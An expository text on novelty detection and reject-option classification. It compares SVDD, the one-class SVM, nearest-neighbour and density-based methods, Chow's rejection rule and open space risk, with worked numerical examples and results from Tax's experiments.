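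Narrowing the kernel is a poor way to reject a large share of the class. When Tax did this to reject half of the training examples, the boundary became ragged and overfitted. Lowering C to leave half of them outside produced a much smoother boundary. With either method, changing the rejection rate requires retraining, because tightening the threshold of an existing SVDD does not guarantee that the densest part of the class stays inside.

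### A plane instead of a sphere

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a different method in 1999, the one-class support vector machine. It looks for a plane that separates the examples from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. After a kernel's mapping Φ, it minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νN)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and accepts an input z if w·Φ(z) ≥ ρ. The vector w is perpendicular to the plane, and ρ sets how far the plane lies from the origin.

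The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1. The weights in the dual problem again add up to 1, but each can now be at most 1/(νN). With 200 examples and ν = 0.05, this limit is 0.1. At most ten examples can reach the limit, so at most ten lie on the wrong side of the plane. At least ten must have nonzero weight for the total to reach 1. In general, ν is the largest share of training examples that can lie on the wrong side of the plane and the smallest share that can be support vectors.

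With a Gaussian kernel, the one-class support vector machine and SVDD give the same classifier if they use the same width and C = 1/(νN). Because K(x, x) = 1, every mapped input Φ(x) lies on the unit sphere around the origin. Its squared distance to the SVDD centre a is then 1 + ‖a‖² − 2a·Φ(x), which decreases as the inner product a·Φ(x) increases. The support vector machine's plane and SVDD's ball cut the same cap from the sphere.

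Without such a kernel they can differ greatly. If the boundary is a plane in the original feature space, the machine accepts inputs at any distance on one side of it.

### Two methods that need only distances

The k-centres method covers a class with k balls of equal radius, each centred on a training example. It chooses the centres to minimise the largest distance from any example to its nearest centre. For the examples 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3 and k = 2, the best centres are 1.2 and 2.3, with a radius of 0.3, so the accepted intervals are 0.9 to 1.5 and 2.0 to 2.6. Extra copies of an example do not change the fit, but the method can place a separate ball on a faulty example. K-means clustering, which minimises the average squared distance, is less sensitive to one remote point. In one of Tax's drawings, the k-centres method put a ball on an isolated example that k-means left out as an outlier.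 The search for centres can stop at a poor solution, so it needs several random starts.

The nearest-neighbour rule NN-d has no parameters to tune. It finds the training example nearest to a new input and accepts the input if it is no farther from that example than the example is from its own nearest neighbour. With the same four examples, the rule accepts an input at 2.8, which is 0.5 from the example at 2.3, because the nearest neighbour of 2.3 is 0.8 away. It rejects an input at 1.85, in the middle of the class, because that input is 0.35 from the example at 1.5, whose nearest neighbour is 0.3 away.

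Tax measured how often the rule rejects genuine members of a uniformly spread class, and found 33% in one dimension, 36% in two and 39% in ten. More training data does not lower these rates. On a line, the rule accepts an input if the gap to its left or right neighbour is smaller than both adjacent gaps. Each case happens one time in three, and both cannot be true at once, so the rule accepts two-thirds of genuine members for any number of training examples.

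The advantage of NN-d is that it follows the data closely. Tax tested it on a class that was wide in two dimensions and thin in the others, like a pancake, with outliers just above and below. A single normal distribution accepted about 85% of both the targets and the outliers. NN-d accepted only about 60% of the targets but rejected almost all the outliers, especially when there were many thin dimensions. Allowing the input to be twice as far away raised acceptance to 80% for targets and 30% for outliers.

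Duplicate examples in the training set harm NN-d more than they harm the other methods. A duplicated example has a neighbour at distance zero, so NN-d rejects every new input nearest to that example unless the input is identical to it. Like the union of balls, NN-d therefore needs a training set without duplicates.

### One description per class

A classifier for several classes can fit a separate description to each class. If exactly one description accepts an input, the classifier assigns the input to that class. If none accepts it, the classifier rejects it as novel. If several accept it, the classifier can reject it as ambiguous or compare how well the descriptions fit.

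Distances to different class descriptions are hard to compare, because a distance of 2 may be large for a compact class and small for a spread-out one. Tax and Duin (2008), in *Growing a multi-class classifier with a reject option*, put the descriptions on a common scale by normalising the average output of each one. Suppose that apples lie on average 1 unit from the centre of the apple description and pears 10 units from the centre of theirs. An input 2 units from the apple centre and 15 from the pear centre is nearer to the apple centre, but dividing each distance by its class average gives 2 for apple and 1.5 for pear, so pear is the better label.

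Tax and Duin contrast this with the usual procedure, which assigns an input to the class with the largest posterior and rejects it if the total density of all classes is below a threshold. A single threshold rejects a larger share of a spread-out class because its density is lower. For example, if two equally common normal classes have means far apart and standard deviations of 1 and 10, a threshold of 0.005 on the total density rejects 0.7% of the compact class and 9.6% of the wide one. With one description per class, the designer can set a separate threshold for each, either to reject the same share of both classes or to draw a tighter boundary around a class where mistakes are dangerous.

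Different classes can have different types of description, such as a density estimate for one and an SVDD for another. Adding a class does not move the boundaries of existing classes, which is useful in face recognition, where people are added to the system one at a time. In Tax and Duin's experiments, class-specific models improved performance significantly on several problems. However, they call their normalisation a heuristic, and equal normalised distances are not guaranteed to mean equally good fits.

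Separate descriptions also leave out what distinguishes one class from another. Tax compared SVDD, trained on one class at a time, with ordinary classifiers trained on that class and all the others. On sonar measurements from two classes, a two-class support vector machine misclassified 11.5% of test objects, while SVDD misclassified 40.3% when trained on the first class and 30.7% when trained on the second. The gap was smaller on measurements of iris flowers, but the ordinary classifiers were usually better. This isn't surprising, since they had been trained on examples from both sides of the boundary and the test contained no inputs from unfamiliar classes. These results are a good reason to use one-class descriptions for rejection and an ordinary classifier to choose between the known classes.

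### Setting two thresholds together

A system that combines classification and rejection has a classification threshold, which is used to choose between known classes, and a rejection threshold, which sets how far from the training data an input may lie. Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues (2006) studied how one affects the other in *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*. Their setup has a target class, known outliers used in training, and unseen outliers that appear only in use. As in Tax's other work, they assume that unseen outliers are spread uniformly around the targets.

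For every combination of the two thresholds, the evaluation measures the shares of targets, known outliers and unseen outliers that are accepted. In a one-dimensional example, even a very loose rejection threshold, far out in the tail of the target class, removes a large part of the space in which unseen outliers could be accepted, while rejecting almost no genuine targets. Tightening the threshold further removes less and less of this space and starts to reject genuine targets.

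The interaction also affects which classifier is best. Landgrebe and colleagues trained three density-based classifiers on two-dimensional artificial data and tested them with and without a rejection threshold. The error in the table is the average of three rates: targets rejected, known outliers accepted, and unseen outliers accepted.

| Classifier | Error without rejection | Error with rejection |
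|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35.3% | 19.7% |
| Quadratic | 42.0% | 11.6% |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 40.4% | 8.7% |

Without rejection, the crude linear classifier did best. The mixture model came second because it fitted its boundary closely around the known outliers and labelled the huge remaining space as target. With rejection, the mixture model came first because it described the target class accurately. A designer who picks a classifier before adding rejection could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

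One recommendation is to set the classification thresholds first, because the known classes have enough examples to weigh different mistakes against each other. The rejection threshold should then enclose the targets as tightly as possible without losing too much classification performance.

Their tests on real data used speech sounds, handwritten digits and satellite measurements, with some classes or clusters withheld from training. In the thesis that includes the study, *Operating Characteristics for the Design and Optimisation of Classification Systems*, Landgrebe (2007) reports that adding rejection changed the error by anything from a 1.8-point increase to a 30-point decrease. The two clear failures involved the nearest-mean classifier, which rejected nothing at low thresholds and lost many targets at high ones. On the speech sounds, rejection reduced the error of a quadratic classifier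 by about 22 points when it used all five features. It gave no improvement when the features were reduced to three, apparently because the reduction discarded the directions in which the unseen sounds differed. The test sets contained only targets and unseen outliers, so these gains are larger than they would be where unseen inputs are rare.

### Measuring how much empty space a classifier claims

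Computer vision researchers arrived at the same problem from the other side, starting with classifiers that label too much. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, use the term open space for the part of feature space far from known examples, all of which a support vector machine still labels. They define the open space risk of a classifier f as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

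where f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x and 0 otherwise, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. A good classifier should minimise the sum of this risk and its error on the training data, with a constant that sets their relative importance.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult) makes "far" precise by defining open space as everything in S outside balls of radius r around the training examples. For the examples 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3 and r = 0.8, the balls cover 0.2 to 3.1. If S runs from −100 to 100, the hard-margin machine with its boundary at 3.3 accepts everything from −100 to 3.3. Of that length of 103.3, 100.4 is open space, so the machine's risk is 100.4/103.3, or about 0.97. This risk approaches 1 as S grows. A classifier that accepts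 only 0.2 to 3.1 has a risk of zero.

That zero risk depends entirely on r. With r = 0.3, the balls cover a length of only 1.7, and the classifier that accepts 0.2 to 3.1 has a risk of 0.41. Open space risk is useful for showing that a half-space describes a class badly, but it cannot be used to find where the class ends, because the choice of r already determines that.

Scheirer and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a second plane parallel to the first, so that the class occupies a slab between them. This removes most of the half-space, although a slab in two or more dimensions still extends without limit along the planes. Bendale and Boult prove that if a score is a non-negative weighted sum of terms that fall steadily with distance from the known examples, some threshold brings the open space risk down to any chosen level, including zero. SVDD with a Gaussian kernel uses a score of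 this form, so it accepts only a bounded region.

Not every rejection rule has this property. A rule that rejects inputs close to the boundary of a linear support vector machine still accepts inputs far from it. A threshold on the largest posterior probability has the same weakness. Bendale and Boult concede that a threshold with zero risk may leave a classifier that accepts hardly anything beyond its training examples, much as SVDD accepted only three specks with s = 0.5. If a system first projects its data onto fewer dimensions, a small risk in the projected space can correspond to a much larger one in the original space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped.

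A system with many classes can give an input the label with the highest score, or the label "unknown" if that score is below a threshold. People then label the unknown inputs, and the system adds any new classes without retraining the old ones.

### Recent versions of the sphere

Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, describe SVDD and the one-class support vector machine as the most widely adopted methods that fit a boundary to a class. Recent applications in their review include detecting faults in rotating machinery and fuel cells. They group improvements to these methods into versions that are less affected by bad training examples, combinations with neural networks that learn the features (such as Deep SVDD), and ways to train faster on large data sets.

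Several of the versions that resist bad examples reintroduce density. One estimates how crowded the neighbourhood of each training example is and gives more weight to examples in crowded areas, which pulls the boundary towards the dense part of the class. Another reduces the influence of examples that look unusual. Both changes are sensible if the unusual examples are faulty measurements. If they are rare but genuine members of the class, the changes undo the main advantage of a domain description. It is impossible to tell which they are from the training data alone.

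Hussein and Anwar conclude that sensitivity to parameters remains a problem, and much of the work they review is about choosing C and s automatically. One method they describe splits the training set, fits SVDD to one part, and searches for parameters that leave few examples from the other part outside the sphere. Minimising that count alone would favour ever larger spheres, so the search has to stop at a chosen error rate.

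Training also takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because the dual problem involves every pair of training examples, and a million examples form about half a trillion pairs. The review also lists poor adaptation to data that change over time. As a machine wears, its normal vibrations may drift outside a boundary fitted when the machine was new, and SVDD will then reject them until someone refits the boundary to new examples.

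## The argument for estimating how likely each input is

A boundary around a class is enough to accept or reject an input. Estimating the density of every class takes more data, but a classifier can then use the same estimates to choose a label, decide on both kinds of rejection, and account for how serious different mistakes are.

### Why Bayes' rule makes the fewest errors

Suppose we know the density and prior of every class, and so can compute the posterior P(k|x). A classifier that gives input x the label k is wrong with probability 1 − P(k|x). Since it can choose the label separately at each x, it has the lowest overall probability of error if it always picks the class with the largest posterior.

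Classes A and B from the earlier example have normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 4. If they are equally common, the best border is at 2 and the classifier mislabels 2.3% of inputs. If 99% of inputs come from A, the best border moves to 3.15 and the error rate falls to 0.28%. A classifier that ignores frequencies would leave the border at 2 and still mislabel 2.3% of inputs, whereas labelling everything A would mislabel only 1%.

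The same reasoning applies when some mistakes are worse than others. Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) gives the example of a classifier that detects cancer from X-rays, where the penalty is 1 for calling a healthy patient ill and 1,000 for calling an ill patient healthy. If the posterior probability of cancer is p, the expected penalty is 1,000p for answering "healthy" and 1 − p for answering "cancer". The second is smaller whenever p is above 1/1001, so the classifier should report cancer even when it is quite unlikely.

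### Chow's rule for ambiguous inputs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when to withhold a label. Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of 0.1, and a correct label has no loss. If m is the largest posterior at x, then labelling the input has an expected loss of 1 − m. This exceeds the loss from rejection when m < 0.9, so the classifier should reject those inputs.

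When A and B are equally common, both posteriors are below 0.9 for inputs between 1.45 and 2.55. Rejecting these inputs, which make up 6.8% of the total, reduces errors from 2.3% to 0.54% of all inputs and the average loss per input from 0.023 to 0.012. If the loss for a rejection were 0.5 or more, the rule would never reject an input, because the larger of two posteriors is always at least 0.5.

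Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. Suppose that raising the required posterior from 0.89 to 0.90 rejects another 1% of inputs. Each of those inputs had a chance of error between 0.10 and 0.11, so the error rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points. If the posteriors are correct, adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without labelled test examples.

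Designers can't always assign a loss to a rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, consider two alternatives. One caps the average loss on accepted inputs and accepts as many inputs as possible. The other fixes the share of inputs to accept and minimizes the average loss on them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of classifier as Chow's formulation. This classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss and rejects the input if that loss is above a threshold, with a random choice sometimes needed for inputs exactly at the threshold.

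When some mistakes are worse than others, the system must decide by expected loss rather than by the largest posterior. If sending an X-ray to a specialist has a loss of 0.1 in the cancer example, the system should answer "healthy" only when p is below 1 in 10,000, and "cancer" only when p is above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9 on the largest posterior, it would send home a patient with a 5% chance of cancer.

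### When the posteriors are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true posterior probabilities, but a real classifier has only estimates of them. Franc and colleagues show that the rule needs only the correct ranking of inputs by expected loss. If the designer adjusts the threshold, errors in the estimates do harm only when they change that ranking.

Suppose one group of inputs belongs to class A with probability 0.85, but the classifier estimates 0.92. Another group belongs to class B with probability 0.92, but the classifier estimates 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier accepts the first group and rejects the second, and both decisions are wrong. No threshold gets both right, because it would have to be above 0.92 to reject the first group and no higher than 0.85 to accept the second.

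Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, propose a separate threshold for each class. In this example, thresholds of 0.95 for A and 0.8 for B would give the right decision for both groups. Fumera et al. report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. Separate thresholds can always match Chow's, since the designer can set them all to the same value, but they can also be more accurate.

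Fumera and colleagues tested this on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using classifiers to tell apart five kinds of land, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Each pixel had 15 measurements, and there were 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. With both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set more closely than one can, so the experiment probably overstates the gain.

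*An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) also found Chow's rule inappropriate for two-class problems when the estimated posteriors were unreliable. So the optimality proof doesn't guarantee that the rule is optimal for a classifier whose posteriors nobody has checked.

### A threshold on the total density

Chow's rule does nothing about novel inputs, because the posterior of B is almost 1 at x = 12. The missing information is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, the total density

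p(x) = Σ p(x|class) P(class),

where the sum runs over the known classes. A classifier that has estimated the class densities already has this number and only needs to keep it.

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addressed a problem in industry, where it was hard to show that a trained neural network would remain reliable in routine use. Bishop treated novel inputs as an important source of errors and studied how the network's reliability depended on the novelty of its inputs. He demonstrated a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. His textbook explains that a model's predictions may be inaccurate where the input density p(x) is low.

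For A and B, a threshold of 0.0133 on the total density rejects 1% of inputs from the known classes and accepts everything from −2.33 to 6.33. Combining it with Chow's threshold of 0.9 gives the right kind of decision for all three inputs from the earlier example.

| Input x | Total density | Largest posterior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.5 | reject as ambiguous |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | label B |
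| 12 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | almost 1 | reject as novel |

The earlier "anything else" class, with its prior of one in a million spread evenly from −1000 to 1000, also gives a threshold of this kind. Its prior times its density is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it is more probable than the known classes together wherever their total density is below that value. On the right, this happens beyond x = 10.3. If unknown inputs are a thousand times more common, this boundary moves only to 9.1, because the tail of a normal density falls steeply. A rough guess at the prior is therefore good enough here, though its accuracy would matter more for a class whose density falls slowly.

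### The smallest region that holds a given share of a class

A geometric argument also supports thresholding a density. A density level set has the smallest volume of all regions that hold the same share of a class. The proof compares the level set L, where p(x) ≥ t for some t > 0, with any other region G that holds at least as much of the class.

1. Set aside the overlap of L and G. Since G holds at least as much probability as L in total, the rest of G holds at least as much as the rest of L.
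2. The density is at least t throughout the rest of L, so that part holds a probability of at least t times its volume.
3. The density is below t throughout the rest of G, so that part holds a probability of at most t times its volume.
4. Together these give t × volume(rest of L) ≤ t × volume(rest of G). Dividing by t and adding back the overlap shows that L is no larger than G.

For example, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of a standard normal distribution and has length 3.92. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95%, but its length is 4.08. The proof doesn't assume any particular shape, so if a class has two separate clusters, its level set can consist of two pieces with a gap between them.

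Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, note that a smallest region is not always a level set. If a class is spread evenly from 0 to 10, any part of that interval with a total length of 9.5 is a smallest region that holds 95% of the class. No density threshold produces such a region, since every level set is either the whole interval or empty. They also recommend specifying the share of the class to enclose instead of a density value, since only the share has an obvious meaning.

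If outliers are spread uniformly, as Tax assumes, the level set therefore accepts the fewest outliers of any rule that keeps the same share of the class. This makes it the most powerful test of whether an input came from the class or from the uniform distribution.

If outliers follow some other known density q(x), the same proof works with volume replaced by probability under q, and the best rule puts a threshold on p(x)/q(x). Suppose that class B is the target and outliers are normal with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the level set from 1.42 to 6.58 accepts 72% of these outliers, as before. The best rule accepts everything below 6.33, which still includes 63% of them. This improvement is small, and the rule carries a large risk if the guess about outliers is wrong, because it would also accept an input at −1,000.

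### The Gaussian model

In practice the density has to come from examples, and Tax compares three ways to estimate it. The simplest is to fit one normal, or Gaussian, distribution to the class. With d features it has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The density is

p(x) = exp(−D²/2) / ((2π)^(d/2) |Σ|^(1/2)), where D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

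D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. With one feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations between x and the mean. The density depends on x only through D², so a threshold on the density is equivalent to a threshold on D².

If the class is normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With two features, the share of the class beyond a value c is exp(−c/2). Setting this share to 0.05 gives c = −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99, so the rule accepts an input if D² ≤ 5.99. With ten features, the 95% threshold is 18.3.

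Suppose apples have an average width of 7 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, an average weight of 150 g with a standard deviation of 20 g, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. An apple 7.5 cm wide that weighs 170 g is one standard deviation above average on both features. Its D² is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 1.1, well within the limit. A fruit of the same width that weighs 130 g is also one standard deviation from average on each feature, but its D² is 10. The model rejects it because wide apples are seldom that light. Measuring weight in kilograms would not change the decision. Engineers also apply this distance to the features inside neural networks.

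The model assumes that the class forms a single cloud with elliptical contours. Tax explains that this is reasonable if every member is a copy of one prototype, changed by many small independent disturbances, because the central limit theorem then leads to a normal distribution. With d features, the model requires estimates of d numbers for the mean and d(d + 1)/2 for the covariance matrix, for a total of 5 numbers for two features, 65 for ten and 5,150 for a hundred. If there are no more examples than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The designer usually fixes this by choosing a small constant and adding it to the matrix's diagonal.

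### Mixtures and Parzen estimates

A mixture of Gaussians models the density of a class as a weighted sum of normal densities, called components, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. The standard fitting procedure starts from a guess at these values and the weights. It divides each example among the components in proportion to their weighted densities at that example, then recalculates each component's weight, mean and covariance matrix from its shares of the examples. It repeats these two steps until the values change little.

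This flexibility requires more data. With ten features, Tax counts 66 numbers to estimate for each cloud, including its weight, so five clouds require 330. The total drops to 105 if each cloud varies independently along each feature, and to 60 if every cloud is round. Tax used round clouds in his experiments because some training sets had only ten examples with ten features.

The designer also has to choose how many clouds to use. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) instead let the mixture grow as it learned the normal states of a system. They then used the threshold from training to decide whether later data were novel, which left fewer settings to choose by hand. They applied the method to finding epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

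The Parzen estimate, which already appeared as a limiting case of SVDD, goes further and puts a bump on every training example:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ (normal density at x, centred on xᵢ, with width h).

Only the width h has to be estimated, commonly by choosing the value that makes each example most probable given the bumps on all the others. The example's own bump is left out because including it would always favour a width of zero.

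A Parzen estimate has only one parameter, but it still needs many examples. It assumes almost nothing about the shape of the class, so the examples have to show where the class is dense and where it is empty. Training takes little computation, but the system has to store all the examples and compare each new input with every one of them. Because the bumps are equally wide in all directions, the choice of units affects the result.

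| Model | Assumption about the class | Numbers to estimate with ten features | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | one elliptical cloud | 65 | more examples than features, preferably many more |
| Mixture of five Gaussians | five elliptical clouds | 330 | enough examples for each cloud |
| Parzen | density varies smoothly | 1 | enough examples to fill every part of the class |

### What the extra effort buys

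A density separates accepted inputs from rejected ones and also ranks them by how well they fit the class. Clémençon and Thomas prove that the best possible novelty scores are those that rank inputs exactly as the density does. "Best" here means that, for any share of the class a designer wants to keep, thresholding the score gives the smallest region containing that share. The same ranking therefore works for every threshold, so the designer can change the false rejection rate from 5% to 1% by moving the threshold, whereas SVDD needs a new fit.

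Posterior probabilities also let the designer revise the losses assigned to errors after training. If the loss for a missed cancer falls from 1,000 to 100, the threshold for reporting cancer rises from 1/1001 to 1/101. The designer would have to retrain a classifier that outputs only labels.

Priors can change too. Bishop points out in his textbook that if cancer occurs in one X-ray in a thousand, a classifier can reach 99.9% accuracy by always answering "healthy", so it may be better to train on equal numbers of both classes. To correct the resulting posteriors, one divides each by its class's share of the training set, multiplies by the class's share of the population, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A posterior of 0.9 for cancer in the balanced set becomes about 0.009 in the population. This does not correct for a training set that contains the wrong mix of cases within a class.

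Finally, probabilities from separate systems can be combined. If an X-ray and a blood test are independent within each class, the posterior given both is proportional to

P(class | X-ray) × P(class | blood) / P(class).

Suppose that two tests each give a 5% probability of cancer on their own, and the prior is 0.1%. Together they give about 73%, because each result is about fifty times the prior. This would have been hidden if each test had reported only the decision "probably healthy".

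Most of these advantages require only posterior probabilities, not class densities. Bishop notes that a model can learn the posteriors directly, which is enough for changing costs, correcting priors, combining tests and applying Chow's rule. This is also less work, since a class density may have a lot of structure that doesn't affect the posteriors. However, such a model doesn't estimate the total density, which is used to reject novel inputs, and this is the main reason to estimate densities.

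### Does it need too much data?

Vapnik objected that a density is harder to learn than a boundary, and defenders of densities partly agree. Bishop calls estimating class densities the most demanding approach to classification, especially with many features. Tax agrees that a flexible estimate needs a large training set, and that a simple model needs less data but may fit the class badly. Scott and Nowak add that guarantees for methods that first estimate a density usually require the density to be smooth everywhere, while methods that look for the region directly need assumptions only near its edge.

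Novelty rejection does not need an accurate density estimate. Replacing p(x) by its square root or logarithm does not change the ranking of inputs, so the level sets stay the same. An estimate can be far too high in the middle of a class and still put the boundary in the right place.

The threshold can also be set without relying on the model. Tax normally sets it by counting, so that the desired share of the training examples lies above it, and says that separate examples might give a better estimate. With 400 separate examples and a target false rejection rate of 5%, the actual rate will usually be within about two percentage points of the target, even if the model fits the class very badly. A poor model's region is still larger than necessary, so it lets in more outliers. Counting also works only if the separate examples are representative of the inputs met in use, and Duin and Pekalska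 doubt that designers can always arrange this.

Large neural networks can now estimate densities for images with thousands of pixels, although they sometimes give unfamiliar images a high density.

Finding the region directly is still difficult when there are many features. Scott and Nowak analysed a method that divides feature space into boxes and selects a small set of them that holds the desired share of the class. Under their conditions on the region's edge, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d, which must be at least 2, is the number of features that affect the region. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee a faster rate under those conditions. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many examples with two relevant features and about 1,000 times as many with ten. The method works without advance information about which features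 are relevant, so irrelevant ones do not slow this rate.

Another way to avoid estimating a density is to scatter artificial outliers uniformly and train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the class. Scott and Nowak suggest this because counting the artificial points inside a region is easier than calculating its volume. But Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) point out that the simple version also works less well when there are many features, for the same reason as in Tax's comparison of the ball and the cube.

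## When training examples do not have the frequencies met in use

A density-based rule rejects the inputs that were rarest in training. If those inputs are common in use, the rule rejects many members of the class, even though the class still occupies the same region. A domain-based rule should avoid this problem, since Duin and Pekalska assume only that the training examples cover the region.

### A triangular density and a uniform one

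Suppose a class occupies the interval from 0 to 1. In training, its density rises linearly from 0 at each end to a peak of 2 in the middle, so it equals 4x on the left half. The share of training inputs below a point a on the left half is therefore 2a². A rule that rejects the rarest 10% of training inputs rejects 5% at each end, so 2a² = 0.05 and a ≈ 0.158. The rule accepts everything from 0.158 to 0.842.

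If the inputs in use are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same rule rejects 2 × 0.158 = 31.6% of genuine members, more than three times the intended rate. In general, a threshold that rejects a share r of triangularly distributed inputs rejects √r of uniformly distributed ones. To reject only 5% in use, the designer would have to reject 0.25% in training, and so set the threshold from the two or three rarest examples in a thousand.

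The opposite mismatch does no such harm, because the danger comes from inputs that are rare in training but common in use. If the training inputs are uniformly distributed and a rule rejects the outermost 10%, it accepts inputs from 0.05 to 0.95 and rejects only 1% of inputs from a triangular distribution.

The problem gets worse with more features. Suppose each feature independently follows the triangular density in training and the uniform density in use, and the threshold again rejects 10% of training inputs.

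| Number of features | Genuine members rejected in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 82% |

With ten features, most inputs drawn uniformly have at least one feature near an end of its range, and such inputs are rare in the training set.

A density-based classifier behaves much like a domain-based one if its threshold is low enough to accept every training example. With one feature and 100 training examples, such a threshold on the true triangular density rejects about 9% of uniformly distributed inputs on average. A simple domain estimate, the interval from the smallest example to the largest, rejects about 13%. But the training example with the lowest density then sets the threshold, and if that example is a faulty measurement, the classifier accepts every input whose density is at least as high.

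A designer who knows how frequencies differ between training and use can correct the density estimate by weighting the training examples. For instance, weighting each example from the triangular density by the inverse of its training density would recover the uniform density. The disagreement is about cases where nobody knows the frequencies in use.

### Twelve methods on representative data

Tax compared twelve one-class classifiers, first on training data with the frequencies met in use and then on training data with different frequencies. Three estimate a density, using a single normal distribution, a mixture of normal distributions, or the Parzen estimate. Another three fit a boundary: k-centres, NN-d and SVDD, which encloses the class in the smallest sphere. The remaining six summarise the class and reject inputs that the summary reproduces badly. They include k-means, an autoencoder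 (a neural network that compresses an input and rebuilds it) and the self-organizing map, which fits a flexible grid of reference points to the data.

The artificial classes had 2, 5 or 10 features and included a round normal cloud, a stretched one, three separate clouds and a banana shape. Training sets ranged from 10 to 100 examples. For every class except a pancake-shaped one like that in Tax's test of NN-d, Tax scattered 1,000 artificial outliers evenly in a box whose sides were 1.5 times the range of the training data. Each result is an average over 25 runs. Tax gave each method reasonable settings but did not tune them to the data.

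The score was the integrated error, which is the share of outliers accepted, integrated over target acceptance rates from 50% to 95%. A perfect method scores 0 and the worst possible score is 0.45. For the round cloud with two features, even a rule based on the true distribution scores about 0.105, because some outliers fall inside the class. With five features this drops to 0.045, so scores are comparable only between methods tested with the same number of features.

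The Parzen estimate was the most dependable method on representative data. It described every class acceptably, although it did somewhat worse on the stretched cloud, where one feature varied four times as much as the others. The single normal distribution adapted to the stretching but fitted the three separate clouds less well. It did surprisingly well on the banana-shaped class, because ignoring the bend added only a few outliers to the accepted region.

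Tests on handwritten digits gave a similar result. Tax trained each method on zeros, treated the other nine digits as outliers, and described the images with four sets of features. The table gives the integrated error multiplied by 100, so the worst possible value is 45.

| Features | Parzen | SVDD | k-means | Self-organizing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zernike moments | 0.45 | 4.63 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
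| Fourier descriptors | 0.04 | 16.22 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Profiles | 0.08 | 9.58 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| Pixels | 0.09 | 17.22 | 1.45 | 0.39 |

Parzen had the lowest error on three of the four feature sets. Tax suspected that SVDD had too few examples.

### Does a boundary need fewer examples?

That explanation fits poorly with the claim, based on Vapnik's advice, that estimating a boundary requires fewer examples than estimating a density. With only 10 training examples from the round cloud, SVDD and k-centres failed completely, while Parzen still worked and did best.

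Part of the failure occurs because SVDD needs a minimum number of support vectors. If 4 of 10 examples become support vectors, SVDD should reject about 40% of new members. When a method cannot reach a target acceptance rate, Tax counts it as accepting every outlier at that rate. Rates from 60% to 95% would therefore add 0.35 to the error, out of a maximum of 0.45. This penalty is reasonable for a user who has to keep most of the class, but it doesn't measure how tightly the sphere fits.

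The task was also easy for the Parzen method, because its single width suits a round cloud, whose features all have the same scale. Other density methods did poorly with 10 examples. The mixture of normal distributions failed, and the single normal distribution came close to the worst possible score when there were also 10 features, because it had to estimate a full covariance matrix. The amount a method has to estimate seems to matter more here than whether it models a density or a boundary.

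SVDD compared better with the other methods when there was more data. On the banana data set with two features and 100 examples, SVDD and Parzen were the two best methods. Vapnik's advice may still hold for some other boundary method, but these experiments give no reason to prefer SVDD when examples are scarce and representative.

### Wrong frequencies in the training set

Tax then drew the training examples from the triangular density in each feature and the test targets from the uniform density over the same square or cube. With 10 examples, Parzen and NN-d still did well. With large samples, SVDD and the self-organizing map did best, and Parzen did worse than even k-means.

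Sample size matters because a Parzen estimate from a few examples has wide bumps, which blur the triangular shape and extend into the corners of the square. With more examples the bumps get narrower, and the estimate comes closer to the training density, including its low values in the corners. Collecting more data in the same wrong proportions therefore makes the density estimate more accurate but no better suited to the frequencies met in use.

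Tax reports that the density methods still worked well in this experiment, though less well than the best methods, but describes their results on unrepresentative data as very poor in the chapter's conclusions. In the summary table, Tax also rates the self-organizing map as unsuitable for such data, although it did well in this experiment.

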